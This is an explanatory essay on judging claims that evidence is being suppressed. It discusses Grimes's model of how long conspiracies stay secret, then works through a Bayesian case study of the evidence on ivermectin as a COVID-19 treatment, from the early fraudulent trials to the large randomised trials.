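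Suppression claims also tend to implicate more people over time. Keeley (1999) argued in *Of Conspiracy Theories* that whenever an investigation finds nothing, a believer has to explain the result as more work by the plotters, so a theory about a few people expands to include the press and the government. Believing it eventually takes "more skepticism than we can stomach". Ross replies in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that plotters needn't recruit the investigators if they can fool them. For instance, if a handful of federal agents had encouraged the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, they might have hidden it well enough that other agencies had nothing to report. This is a fair reply about a crime, where the plotters may control most of the evidence, but it is weaker for a drug, because investigators can give the drug to new patients and count the deaths.

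### A formula for how long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Suppose each of N insiders has a probability p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that they arrive at random, like cars at a traffic light. The chance that the plot has come to light by year t is then:

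L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A few weeks later, Grimes (2016) published *Correction*, which changed the formula for plots whose insiders die or leave. His first version had implied that the chance of a plot having come to light could fall over time, which is impossible. The formula above still holds when the number of insiders is constant.

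He estimated p from three real cases. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had about 30,000 staff and kept its mass surveillance of internet users secret for about six years, until Edward Snowden exposed it. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis to observe the disease. The third case was faulty forensic science at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). He assumed that each plot had at least a 50% chance of coming to light by the time it did, which gave a lower limit for p. He used the smallest of the three limits, 4.09 in a million per person per year from the NSA case, so that the model would favor conspiracies staying secret.

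| Number of insiders | Chance of exposure within 5 years | Time until exposure is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 411,000 (peak NASA workforce) | 98% | 3.7 years |
| 22,000 (staff of two public health agencies) | 35% | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 2% | about 730 years |
| 100 | 0.2% | about 7,300 years |

Grimes's formula is strong evidence against a faked moon landing that involved everyone at NASA, but very weak evidence against a plot of a thousand people. He still concludes that plots with 1,000 or more members "quickly become untenable". He reaches this conclusion only because he counts a plot as untenable once its chance of exposure passes 5%. A movement could accept his model and still believe in a plot with a 90% chance of staying secret.

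The neighbour can use the formula to estimate s. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that officials would try to hide a working drug. If 22,000 people had to keep quiet for five years, they would have a 65% chance of succeeding, so s is 10% × 65%, or 6.5%. If 411,000 people had to, s is about 0.2%. The formula lowers s substantially only when the plot would need a very large number of people.

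The formula also underestimates how quickly very large plots would be exposed. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly leak rate. That chance can't exceed 1, so the formula never allows more than one leak a year on average, however many people know, and exposure can never be 95% likely in under three years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks instead and found that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The yearly formula gives about 160 weeks for the same people. Using N × p as the leak rate avoids the problem and gives about 43 weeks. For plots of a few thousand people, all three methods give almost the same result.

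### Where the formula goes wrong

The more serious objections are to the numbers that go into the formula. Grimes estimated p from three plots, all of which came to light. Hagen repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can list the secrets people have successfully kept, so nobody knows what share of plots fail. Grimes admits this could make p too high but thinks his other cautious choices more than compensate.

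The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen helped show how many corporate frauds stay hidden. After the scandal at its client Enron in 2001, new auditors, journalists and others looked much harder at the firm's other clients. The extra misconduct they found implies that at most about a third of frauds at large American companies normally come to light. A few managers can carry out such a fraud, so this doesn't contradict the formula, but it makes "someone would have talked" a poor argument against a small plot.

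Another objection is that insiders don't decide separately whether to talk. They share the same loyalties and fear the same punishments, and when one speaks up others may follow. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group of 22,000 is so disciplined that its p is a hundredth of the usual figure. The chance of its secret lasting 35 years is then 14% instead of 5%, and that chance falls only slowly in later years.

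Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that few people in a plot need to know its full extent. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff, which made p small and exposure seem less likely, but he also counted all 411,000 people at NASA, which made N large and exposure seem more likely. These choices partly cancel. Because he divided by the whole staff, his p is the chance of exposure per employee, informed or not, and he can apply it to another organisation's whole staff if a similar share of them could find out. If the share is much smaller, his method overstates the chance of exposure. Hagen thinks that perhaps a few hundred people would have been able to reveal a faked moon landing. With 300 insiders and the same p, exposure becomes 95% likely only after about 2,400 years.

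Hagen also points out that Grimes dated the Tuskegee plot from 1947, when penicillin had become a known cure, although doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting 40 years instead of 25 lowers that case's estimate of p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, which changes little. Under the formula, a plot with 6,700 potential leakers has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so Hagen is wrong that Tuskegee's lasting that long proves the analysis invalid.

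His strongest objection is that a leak may not be enough. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the technician Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, to little effect. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before the press took it up in 1972. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. So the neighbour should ask whether anyone has produced records that others can check, not just whether anyone has talked. This applies to the activist's whistleblower too. A former official who says his agency buried the evidence is giving testimony, and the neighbour should judge his reliability in the same way as hers.

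### Hiding a file and hiding a fact

In his 2021 paper, Grimes argues that a plot to hide a medical fact would have to include everyone who might check it, because scientists check each other's work. This is his answer to the objection that only a few people need to know. His argument is stronger for the effect of a pill that any hospital can buy than for a file that only one company holds and can keep secret.

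Cigarette companies hid what they knew about smoking, but they never managed to hide the danger itself. By the early 1960s, people inside the American industry had privately accepted that nicotine was addictive and that smoking was linked to cancer, yet the companies denied both in public for decades. Proof of this came out in the 1990s, when somebody leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson and lawsuits then forced the industry to release millions more. But Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had already published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General had declared it a cause in 1964.

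Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a similar case on a smaller scale. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a Merck-funded trial that left out three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. The journal's editors reported in 2005 that at least two of the trial's authors had known about them well before publication. Merck argued that they had happened after the agreed cut-off date. The US drug regulator had already put fuller figures on its website in early 2001. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another of its own trials found more heart attacks and strokes.

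In both cases a company or a single industry concealed harm from a product it sold, and it held records that nobody else had. To hide that a cheap generic drug cures COVID-19, dozens of regulators with no common owner would have to conceal a benefit, although many of them answer to governments that would want a cheap cure, and any doctor with enough patients could discover the benefit. Vioxx is a good reason to suspect a company's account of its own drug, but a much weaker reason to think that every regulator could hide the truth about somebody else's.

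Rigged research can only be caught if other researchers check it. Hagen describes a radio debate in which Grimes told Andrew Wakefield that a plot to hide a link between vaccines and autism would need at least 25,000 people. Wakefield replied that it had taken five to produce the data he claimed was fraudulent. Grimes's formula is no help against a plot that small. The better answer is that other researchers can look for the same link in other children, as a Danish team did with more than 650,000 of them and found none. But Hagen is right that a few rigged studies could sway opinion on a question that few people have studied. So the neighbour should count both the insiders and the independent teams that have tested the drug.

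### Silence that needs no plot

Evidence can also be missing because nobody produced it or nobody talks about it. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug whose patent has expired, since its competitors could sell the same pills. The lack of evidence then counts less against the activist's claim, as it did when there was only an even chance that anyone had looked. An activist's complaint that nobody will fund a trial can be true without any plot, and the remedy is to fund one.

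Researchers and journals also leave results unpublished, but mostly the dull ones. Grimes notes that journals prefer positive findings, so a team that found a link between phone masts and COVID-19 would find it easier to publish than a team that found none. Leaving negative results unpublished therefore tends to make a useless drug look better than it is.

Social media companies deliberately removed material about COVID-19, and YouTube's published rules forbade videos claiming that ivermectin was an effective treatment. People can reasonably object to such rules, but the rules applied to videos, and a researcher with a favourable trial could still send it to a journal or post it on a server for unpublished papers. The neighbour should ignore the lack of favourable videos on a site that removes them, but give the usual weight to a lack of favourable trials.

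People may also ignore something that many of them know. Dentith gives the example of citizens in the 1970s who knew that the police planted evidence but let it pass because they trusted the police to pick the right people. Doctors might similarly avoid a subject that has become embarrassing. To the victims this can look just like a cover-up, but nobody has to organise it, so the number of insiders doesn't matter. A single team that doesn't mind embarrassment can also break the silence by running the trial.

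### When officials behave as if they were hiding something

Suppression claims often start from something officials really did. *On the Origin of Conspiracy Theories* (Brooks, 2023) starts from the public's expectation that experts will answer questions fairly. When someone raises an apparent problem with the accepted view and an expert replies with insults, people have to explain the insults as well as the problem. They may decide the expert is arrogant, biased or out of his depth, and trust him less. Or they may decide he isn't trying to find the truth at all, and suspect a plot.

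Brooks illustrates this with Smith, who notices that her husband, Jones, is getting far more calls than usual. When she asks, he denies it and suggests she is imagining things, which is unlike him, so she wonders if he is having an affair. In fact he is planning her surprise party. She is right that he is hiding something but wrong about what it is.

In 1947 an object crashed near Roswell, New Mexico. The army first announced that it had recovered a "flying disc" and then said it was a weather balloon. Decades later the US Air Force concluded that the debris had probably come from a secret programme that used balloons to detect Soviet atomic tests. Officials had covered something up, but it wasn't a spacecraft. Similarly, someone who learns that an agency has concealed some emails about a drug has more reason to think the agency conceals things, but still doesn't know that the emails show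 the drug works.

Rudeness is weaker evidence of a plot than concealment is, because experts who are tired of a subject are often rude with nothing to hide. Alfred Wegener's critics called him crazy for proposing that the continents move. They were wrong, but Brooks treats this as a reason to think less of them as experts, not as a sign of a plot. If officials insult their critics 60% of the time when they are hiding something and 40% of the time when they aren't, an insult raises the probability of a plot from 1% to about 1.5%.

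A dismissive reply has a larger effect on how much weight the official's word deserves. If he would have dismissed the drug without reading the trials, his dismissal has a likelihood ratio near 1, like the activist's praise, and is barely evidence either way. The neighbour should then give more weight to people who did read the trials. Brooks thinks experts could prevent some conspiracy theories by answering questions properly. This seems plausible, but he gives examples and doesn't measure the effect.

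### Dexamethasone as a test

The activist may claim more specifically that health agencies blocked cheap COVID-19 drugs to protect the profits of expensive ones. This can be tested because there were other cheap drugs, such as dexamethasone, an unpatented steroid that doctors have used since around 1960. Oxford researchers tested it in British hospitals in the publicly funded RECOVERY trial and announced the result on 16 June 2020. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those given only the usual care. Patients who didn't need oxygen got no benefit.

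Britain's health service adopted the drug the same day. An official American panel recommended it within about ten days, and the World Health Organization followed in September. RECOVERY also tested other cheap drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, colchicine and aspirin, and found that they didn't reduce deaths.

If the agencies had a policy of blocking cheap drugs, there might be a 5% chance that they would adopt a cheap drug so quickly after a result like this. Without such a policy, the chance might be 90%. Someone who began 30% confident that the policy existed should now be about 2% confident.

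The activist could narrow her claim by arguing that dexamethasone was no threat to the vaccines because it helps people who are already very ill, but that a pill for early treatment might have been. American law allows regulators to authorise an unapproved product in an emergency only if there is no adequate, approved and available alternative, and some campaigners argue that a recognised treatment would have prevented the vaccines' emergency authorisation. Dexamethasone is weaker evidence against this narrower claim. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fully approved the antiviral remdesivir as a COVID-19 treatment in October 2020, and it still authorised the first vaccine that December.

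Fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, is a better case for her. A large Brazilian trial found that outpatients with COVID-19 who took it were less likely to need prolonged emergency care or transfer to a hospital, yet in 2022 the FDA declined to authorise it for the disease. The agency may have been too cautious. But *The Lancet Global Health* published the trial and the FDA published its reasons, so a doctor could read both and conclude that the agency was wrong without supposing that it had hidden anything.

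## Worked case: ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19

Ivermectin is a valuable drug against parasites. Merck has donated it for decades in countries where a worm causes river blindness, and doctors and vets have used billions of doses. Its inventors shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 2015. Because it is cheap and very safe at normal doses, people could reasonably hope in 2020 that it would also work against COVID-19, without believing any conspiracy theory.

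### From the dish to the medicine kit

In April 2020 researchers reported that ivermectin stopped the new virus from multiplying in cells in a laboratory dish. After 48 hours the treated cells contained about 5,000 times less of the virus's genetic material, according to the review *Understanding Viral Infection Mechanisms and Patient Symptoms*. However, O'Mathúna (2022) writes in *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* that the dose was 50 to 100 times the equivalent of what regulators have approved for people, and that some news reports left this out.

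The same month, a preprint (a paper posted online before other scientists have reviewed it) seemed to supply the missing evidence from patients. It used a database from Surgisphere, a small American company, and reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients given ivermectin had died, against 18.6% of the others. A second version, which compared similar patients, gave 1.4% and 8.5%. Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan doctor who had studied ivermectin in Africa, noticed that the data included three patients on ventilators in African hospitals at a time when doctors had identified only two COVID-19 patients on the continent. Some of the co-authors later took the preprint down.

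Governments had already begun to recommend ivermectin. Peru added it to its treatment guidelines in May 2020, and its health minister said there was no time to wait for scientific evidence. Bolivia followed, although its minister admitted that nobody had shown the drug to work. By June as many as eight Latin American countries were handing it out in medicine kits, according to *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*. Researchers in the region then struggled to run proper trials, because patients didn't want to risk being assigned to the group that got no ivermectin. Peru dropped the drug from its guidelines that October, after cases and deaths had kept climbing. The drug's first powerful supporters were health ministries, so someone who judged it by its supporters in mid-2020 would have found little to object to.

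### The doctors' campaign

In the United States, a group of intensive-care doctors called the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance led the campaign. Its best-known member, Pierre Kory, told a Senate committee in December 2020 that ivermectin had miraculous effects. Kory was a practicing doctor who had treated many very ill patients, but he was not an established researcher on antiviral drugs. That puts him below the level on Anderson's ladder of expertise where a layperson should start giving someone's word much weight. Ivermectin prescriptions filled by American pharmacies rose from about 3,600 a week before the pandemic to more than 39,000 a week in early April 2021.

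Campaigners soon attributed the agencies' disagreement with them to Merck's financial interests. Merck's patent on ivermectin had expired, and the company was developing a new antiviral that it could sell at a high price. When Merck said in February 2021 that it had seen no meaningful evidence that ivermectin worked against COVID-19, campaigners took the statement as proof of this motive. Merck did have a financial motive to dismiss ivermectin, so its statement deserved less weight, but discounting the statement doesn't provide evidence that the drug works.

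RealClearInvestigations' *Did Dismissals of Safe Outpatient Drugs Cause Needless COVID Deaths* (2021) sets out a more modest complaint from some of the dissenting doctors. Between 12% and 38% of American prescriptions are for uses the regulator never approved, yet Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, wanted doctors to give COVID-19 patients only drugs that had passed randomised, placebo-controlled trials, which can take months or years. Reasonable people disagreed about how much evidence a doctor needs in an emergency, and the complaint doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything.

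When people began poisoning themselves with veterinary ivermectin, the FDA tweeted, "You are not a horse. You are not a cow." The warning was sound, but people whose doctors had prescribed the human version took it as an insult, and Brooks thinks this kind of reply breeds suspicion.

### A trial that never added up

In NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), infectious disease doctor Paul Sax describes how he briefly came to think the drug might work. He had dismissed the laboratory result because of the dose. A former colleague told him that nobody in a nursing home had died since it started using ivermectin, and he found this hopeful but not proof. Graphs of countries that used the drug did not impress him. Kory's group put him off because its enthusiasm seemed religious to him and it combined many treatments at once.

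Sax changed his mind because of a meta-analysis that Andrew Hill, a respected HIV researcher, presented around the start of 2021. Hill had pooled several randomised trials and found a risk ratio for death of 0.17, which means that treated patients died 83% less often. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.08 to 0.35. Hill had also contacted the researchers behind the largest trials, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. Sax accepted Hill's paper for *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, the journal he edits. By then more trials had come in and the estimated reduction in deaths had shrunk to 56%, which was still large.

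Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt reported one of the most important trials in a preprint. It covered 600 patients in six groups, and in one comparison 2 patients died with ivermectin and 20 without it. In the summer of 2021 a few researchers and reporters obtained the patient records. About 79 of the entries were duplicates, and some patients had died before the trial began. Investigators also found plagiarised passages in the text. Research Square, the website that hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 15 July 2021.

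Hill told Sax at once and offered to retract his paper. His team then redid the analysis, sorting the trials by risk of bias and checking raw data where they could get it. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) reported that the survival benefit had come mostly from bad trials. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 in the suspect trial and 0.96 in the trials at low risk of bias, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.66.

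Trials of ivermectin for prevention had similar problems. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, found four randomised trials with 1,974 participants. They rated one as potentially fraudulent, two as at high risk of bias and the last as raising some concerns. One Egyptian trial reported symptoms in 7% of people who took the drug and 58% of those who didn't, but it stopped recruiting the comparison group halfway through while still recruiting people to take the drug. Anyone with the records could repeat the reviewers' checks, which covered whether the groups were alike at the start, whether people joined both groups at around the same dates, and whether any participants appeared twice.

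The news site Medical Brief reports that investigators who examined 26 ivermectin studies found serious errors or signs of possible fraud in more than a third.

### Thirty studies on one website

By late 2021 the most persuasive case for ivermectin was on ivmmeta.com, a website whose anonymous authors collect every study they can find. Scott Alexander's *Ivermectin* (2021), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, goes through the site's list of 30 early treatment studies one by one. Ivermectin did better than the comparison in 26 of them. If the drug did nothing and each study were a fair coin toss, it would come out ahead in at least 26 about once in 34,000 tries, so luck does not explain the result.

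The way the website scored the studies partly explains why ivermectin looked effective. It took the most serious outcome in each, usually death or hospital admission, so in a small trial a single death in the control group and none in the ivermectin group could look like a huge benefit. Many of the studies also had no proper comparison group. One compared its patients with a control group that the author had partly constructed from published papers. Another gave ivermectin mostly to people without symptoms and hydroxychloroquine to sick ones. In a French nursing home, 10 residents agreed to take the drug and 15 didn't, and Alexander wonders whether residents with dementia, who couldn't consent, ended up among the 15.

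Alexander dropped every study that he or Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, one of the people investigating fraud in these trials, found suspect, which left eleven. Their results still leaned towards ivermectin. A simple test gave p-values (the chance of a result at least this strong if the drug does nothing) of 0.15 or 0.04, depending on which outcomes he counted. A reader later told him that the standard method for combining trials gives 0.03 and 0.005. He added this to the post and admitted that it made the benefit look clear, though he had originally called it debatable. He also later corrected some of his accusations against particular researchers.

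Removing the bad studies left a small effect, in small trials, and Alexander thought parasitic worms might explain it.

### Worms

The roundworm *Strongyloides* is common in parts of Latin America, Asia and Africa, and can live in someone's gut without causing much trouble. Doctors often give COVID-19 patients corticosteroids, which suppress the immune system and can let the worm multiply and spread through the body. This condition may kill as many as 90% of those who get it. Ivermectin kills the worm, so in a trial in one of these regions, it would save lives among patients who carry the worm even if it did nothing to the virus, because patients in the comparison group would get steroids without that protection.

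Bitterman, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19*, tested whether ivermectin's apparent benefit depended on how common *Strongyloides* worms were locally. After excluding trials suspected of fraud, they analyzed 12 trials with 3,901 patients. In the four trials from places where the worm was more common than the world average of 8.1%, the risk ratio for death was 0.25 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.70). In the other eight, it was 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18). The later review *Strongyloides and COVID-19* repeats the explanation that the worm accounts for the difference, which has become popular.

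The worm hypothesis is good, but the evidence for it is thin. The trials recorded so few deaths that one or two more or fewer could change the result. The difference between the two groups of trials had a p-value of 0.03, and Bitterman's team estimate that each extra 5 percentage points of worm prevalence cuts the risk ratio by 39%, with an interval from under 1% to 62%. They used average infection rates for countries or regions because most of the trials never tested patients for worms. They also lacked full information on steroids, which matter a great deal to the mechanism. In the trial from Colombia, which had the highest worm prevalence in the set, only 3% to 6% of patients received steroids. Places with more worms also differ in other ways, such as how their hospitals run trials. Alexander also notes that worms can't explain why some trials found that patients cleared the virus sooner.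 He gave the hypothesis about even odds, which seems fair.

Whether or not Bitterman's team are right, it makes sense for the neighbour to look at larger trials in places with few worms. If they are right, ivermectin helps people who have worms, and a doctor about to give steroids to someone from a region where worms are common already had a good reason to use it. If they are wrong, the remaining evidence is still a handful of small trials.

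### The large trials

Those trials came out between 2022 and 2024. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (2022) reports on TOGETHER, a placebo-controlled trial in Brazil. The trial enrolled people who had been ill for up to a week and had at least one risk factor for severe disease, and counted those who went to hospital or spent more than six hours under observation in an emergency department. ACTIV-6, in the United States, tested two doses. Naggie, Boulware and colleagues reported on the lower dose in *Effect of Ivermectin vs Placebo on Time to Sustained Recovery in Outpatients* (2022) and the higher dose in *Effect of Higher-Dose Ivermectin for 6 Days vs Placebo* (2023). Bramante, Huling and colleagues ran COVID-OUT, also in the United States, and published it as *Randomized Trial of Metformin, Ivermectin, and Fluvoxamine for Covid-19*. Hayward, Yu and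 colleagues (2024) describe the British trial, PRINCIPLE, in *Ivermectin for COVID-19 in adults in the community (PRINCIPLE)*.

| Trial | Patients (ivermectin / comparison) | Daily dose per kg of body weight | Serious illness, ivermectin against comparison | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER | 679 / 679 | 400 µg for 3 days | 14.7% v 16.3%; risk ratio 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16) | No significant difference |
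| ACTIV-6, lower dose | 817 / 774 | 400 µg for 3 days | 10 v 9 hospital admissions or deaths | 12 v 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose | 602 / 604 | 600 µg for 6 days | 5.7% v 6.0%, including urgent care visits | 11 v 11 days |
| COVID-OUT | 1,323 analysed, across three drugs | About 400 µg for 3 days | Odds ratio 1.05 (0.76 to 1.45), including low blood oxygen | Not the main question |
| PRINCIPLE | 2,157 / 3,256 | 300–400 µg for 3 days | Odds ratio 1.02 (0.63 to 1.62) | About 2 days sooner |

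(An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when the outcome is uncommon, and 1 again means no difference.)

Ivermectin's best result came from PRINCIPLE, where patients who took it reported recovering about two days sooner than the others. Hayward and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefit was too small to matter, because they had decided in advance to look for a recovery rate at least 20% faster, and they found 15%. A campaigner could reasonably object that the planners had expected a 20% improvement to mean a day and a half, so the drug beat the target in days while missing it in percentages. The bigger problem is that PRINCIPLE gave no placebo, so patients knew whether they were taking the drug when they judged their own recovery. In ACTIV-6, where nobody knew who was taking the drug, the lower dose shortened illness by about a day, which could have been chance, and the higher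 dose didn't shorten it at all.

*The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 randomised trials with 23,243 participants. The risk ratio for death was 0.94 among hospital patients (interval 0.74 to 1.20) and 0.88 among outpatients (interval 0.55 to 1.42). Without the eight trials at high risk of bias, the overall ratio was 0.93. Wang and colleagues say ivermectin probably failed because it stops the virus in a standard line of laboratory cells but not in cells from human airways, and because little of the drug reaches the airways in a form that could act there.

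"No statistically significant difference" is easy to misread as "no difference". The interval for hospital deaths is compatible with a drug that prevents a quarter of them and with one that causes a fifth more. Using the usual bell-curve approximation, a result of 0.94 is roughly as likely if ivermectin cuts hospital deaths by 10% as if it does nothing. Compared with no effect, the result is about a fifth as likely if the drug cuts deaths by 25%, and hundreds of thousands of times less likely if it halves them. The evidence on deaths is much weaker for outpatients, because so few of them die. The outpatient result is only about 13 times less likely if ivermectin halves deaths than if it does nothing, although TOGETHER's count of hospital visits makes a halving look less plausible than that.

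In the same analysis, patients in trials from 2020 to 2022 were less likely to need a ventilator if they took ivermectin (ratio 0.67, interval 0.47 to 0.97). In the five later trials the estimate was 2.13, but its interval was so wide that the result is almost uninformative. With so many comparisons, one or two will look significant by chance. The pooled ratio for preventing infection was 0.37, but its interval ran from 0.12 to 1.20. It also came from only four trials, in a field where Hill's team had found no trial at low risk of bias.

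A trial in hospitals, mostly in Pakistan, might have narrowed the estimate for hospital patients. Critical Care Reviews' *REMAP-CAP Ivermectin for COVID-19* explains that the trial closed after only 153 patients had joined, partly because the outpatient trials had persuaded people that there was no benefit to find. A modest benefit in hospital therefore remains possible, and may stay so, because hardly anybody wants to pay for the very large trial needed to rule it out.

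### Marinos's case against the large trials

Alexandros Marinos, who writes the newsletter *Do Your Own Research*, has examined these trials more closely than most of their defenders. In *Waiting for PRINCIPLE* he objects that the trial gave heavy patients too little ivermectin, and his arithmetic is right. PRINCIPLE gave 30 mg a day to everyone above 84 kg, so a 120 kg patient received 250 µg per kg, well below the target of 300 to 400. TOGETHER stopped increasing the dose at 90 kg. Heavy people are more likely to become severely ill, so the trials under-dosed some of the patients with the most to gain. Marinos could find no medical reason for these limits.

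He also objects that PRINCIPLE began as a trial for older people and later opened to all adults. This matters too, because younger people seldom go to hospital, and a trial with few hospital admissions can't show that a drug prevents them. Hayward and colleagues make a similar point about the American trials, which they call arguably too small to detect a difference in admissions.

These objections deserve answers on their merits, whatever else Marinos believes, because anyone can check a dosing table. Patients in the higher-dose arm of ACTIV-6 received three times as much drug in total as those in the lower-dose arm, and did no better. CIDRAP's *Higher ivermectin dose, longer duration still futile for COVID, trial finds* notes that some experts had called the earlier dose insufficient, so this trial tested their prediction directly. The trials that campaigners cite in the drug's favour also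 used much less of it. One of the best, from Bangladesh, gave patients a single 12 mg dose, while a heavy patient in PRINCIPLE took 90 mg over three days. If 90 mg was too little to work, 12 mg can hardly have worked, and something else must explain the result in Bangladesh.

The complaint about young patients is a good reason to ignore the handful of hospital admissions in ACTIV-6 and rely on TOGETHER instead. TOGETHER's patients all had a risk factor, and the trial had 211 serious events.

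TOGETHER's funding and its other results are evidence against a claim campaigners might make, that the researchers wanted ivermectin to fail. The money came from two charitable funds, not from a company with a rival treatment. The same project ran the Brazilian fluvoxamine trial, which found that a cheap pill helped. A team trying to suppress evidence for cheap drugs would have been unlikely to publish that result.

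### Three dates

The neighbour can now apply the earlier steps at three points in time to see how the answer changes. To be precise, the claim tested here is that ivermectin halves the risk of death or hospital admission, which is slightly weaker than what most campaigners claimed. The numbers are illustrative.

His prior is 5%. Old drugs that stop a virus in a dish rarely help patients much, and this one did so only at a dose that people can't safely take. Later experience suggests that 5% wasn't too low. According to *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials*, PRINCIPLE published results on six drugs, and none met the trial's standard for preventing hospital admission and death.

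**Early 2021.** Hill's first estimate was a risk ratio of 0.17. Suppose sound trials would produce a result this extreme 0.1% of the time if the drug is useless and 80% of the time if it works. But the pooled trials might be unsound, because of fraud or careless methods, and unsound trials might look this good 60% of the time whether or not the drug works. The calculation is the same as for an unreliable witness, with the trials in place of the activist.

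| Chance that the pooled trials are unsound | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 98% |
| 5% | 26 | 57% |
| 20% | 6.3 | 25% |
| 40% | 3.0 | 14% |
| 91% | 1.1 | 6% |

The narrow confidence interval around 0.17 accounted only for chance, which was the smallest concern. A doctor who saw a 20% risk that the trials were unsound should have been about 25% confident, which is close to how Sax wrote at the time. He thought the results looked stronger than they ever had for hydroxychloroquine, but supported the official advice not to use ivermectin until more trials came in. The last row uses what investigators found later. If a third of ivermectin studies were seriously flawed, a pool of six has a 91% chance of containing at least one, and a single extreme study can distort the average. Anyone who had known that figure would have hardly moved from 5%.

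Without reading any trial, the neighbour could have weighed the activist's endorsement and the agencies' advice. At 30% trust, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.32. The agencies weren't recommending the drug, but the large trials had yet to report, so their caution was only slightly more likely if the drug was useless than if it worked, with a ratio of perhaps 0.9. Together these give him a 6% probability that the drug works.

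By late 2021 the Elgazzar preprint had been withdrawn, so the neighbour should drop Hill's result from the calculation, which returns him to 5% but no lower. The small trials that survived the fraud checks still favour the drug. He could give them a likelihood ratio of 3, or 1.5 if he accepts the worm explanation. TOGETHER had also reported 86 hospital admissions among 677 patients on ivermectin and 95 among 678 on placebo. A sound trial of that size would miss a halving of admissions perhaps 5% of the time, and would find no benefit from a useless drug 95% of the time. If he allows a 20% chance that some flaw, such as the dose, would have hidden the effect anyway, the likelihood ratio for TOGETHER is 0.24. His probability is then about 4%, or 2% with the worm explanation.

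Alexander was 85% to 90% confident that the drug doesn't noticeably reduce deaths in people without parasites. That leaves a 10% to 15% chance that it does, which is higher than 4% partly because he was judging a less demanding claim than a halving. *Ivermectin to prevent hospitalizations in patients with COVID-19 (IVERCOR-COVID19)*, an Argentine trial of 501 people published that year, shows why he hesitated. In the ivermectin group, 5.6% went to hospital, compared with 8.4% in the placebo group. That difference would matter if it were real, but it could easily be luck.

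Without the trials, the neighbour would have noticed that the agencies had had time to look at ivermectin and still rejected it. Applying the earlier ratio of 0.22, he arrives at 1.5%. By then there was also more reason to doubt the campaigners. Alexander had the impression that support for ivermectin overlapped heavily with denial that the vaccines worked, and a medical journal had retracted one of Kory's papers because of inaccurate hospital death figures. The retraction matters more, because it concerns how carefully Kory reports this kind of evidence.

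**After the large trials.** TOGETHER, COVID-OUT and PRINCIPLE were each large enough to provide some evidence about serious illness, and none found that ivermectin reduced it. If their flaws were independent, the chance that the drug works would be negligible. But Marinos argues that they shared a flaw, in which case the second and third trials add little evidence to the first. The neighbour can make his own estimate of the chance that the drug works.

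| Chance that a shared flaw would hide a real benefit in all three | New probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 14% |

After the higher-dose trial, 5% seems about right for the dose. If Marinos were right about everything and the three trials were worthless, the neighbour would be at 14%, as the last row shows, which is where the surviving small trials leave him. Criticism of the large trials can only remove evidence against the drug, just as a successful suppression claim could only bring him back to his starting point.

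| Date | Without reading any trial | After reading the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 6% | 25% |
| Late 2021 | 1.5% | 4% |
| After the large trials | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The last figure in the middle column assumes that his trust in the activist has fallen to 10%. He shouldn't multiply the two columns together, because the agencies reached their position largely by reading the same trials. The figures are also only for the claim that ivermectin halves deaths. There is little evidence on whether it cuts them by 5% or 10%.

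### What distrust of the advocates could not catch

The middle column was more accurate at the first two dates. Someone in early 2021 who knew nothing about the trials and had a low opinion of the people promoting the drug was closer to the truth than a careful specialist who had read the best analysis available. But the supporters hadn't made the mistake, so this result doesn't vindicate judging claims by their supporters. An Egyptian team produced the bad records, and a respected scientist in Britain pooled them. Doubts about Kory's group were no reason to suspect that an Egyptian trial contained the same patients several times. If the records had been genuine, the sceptic would have stayed at 6% and been badly wrong about a drug that saved lives.

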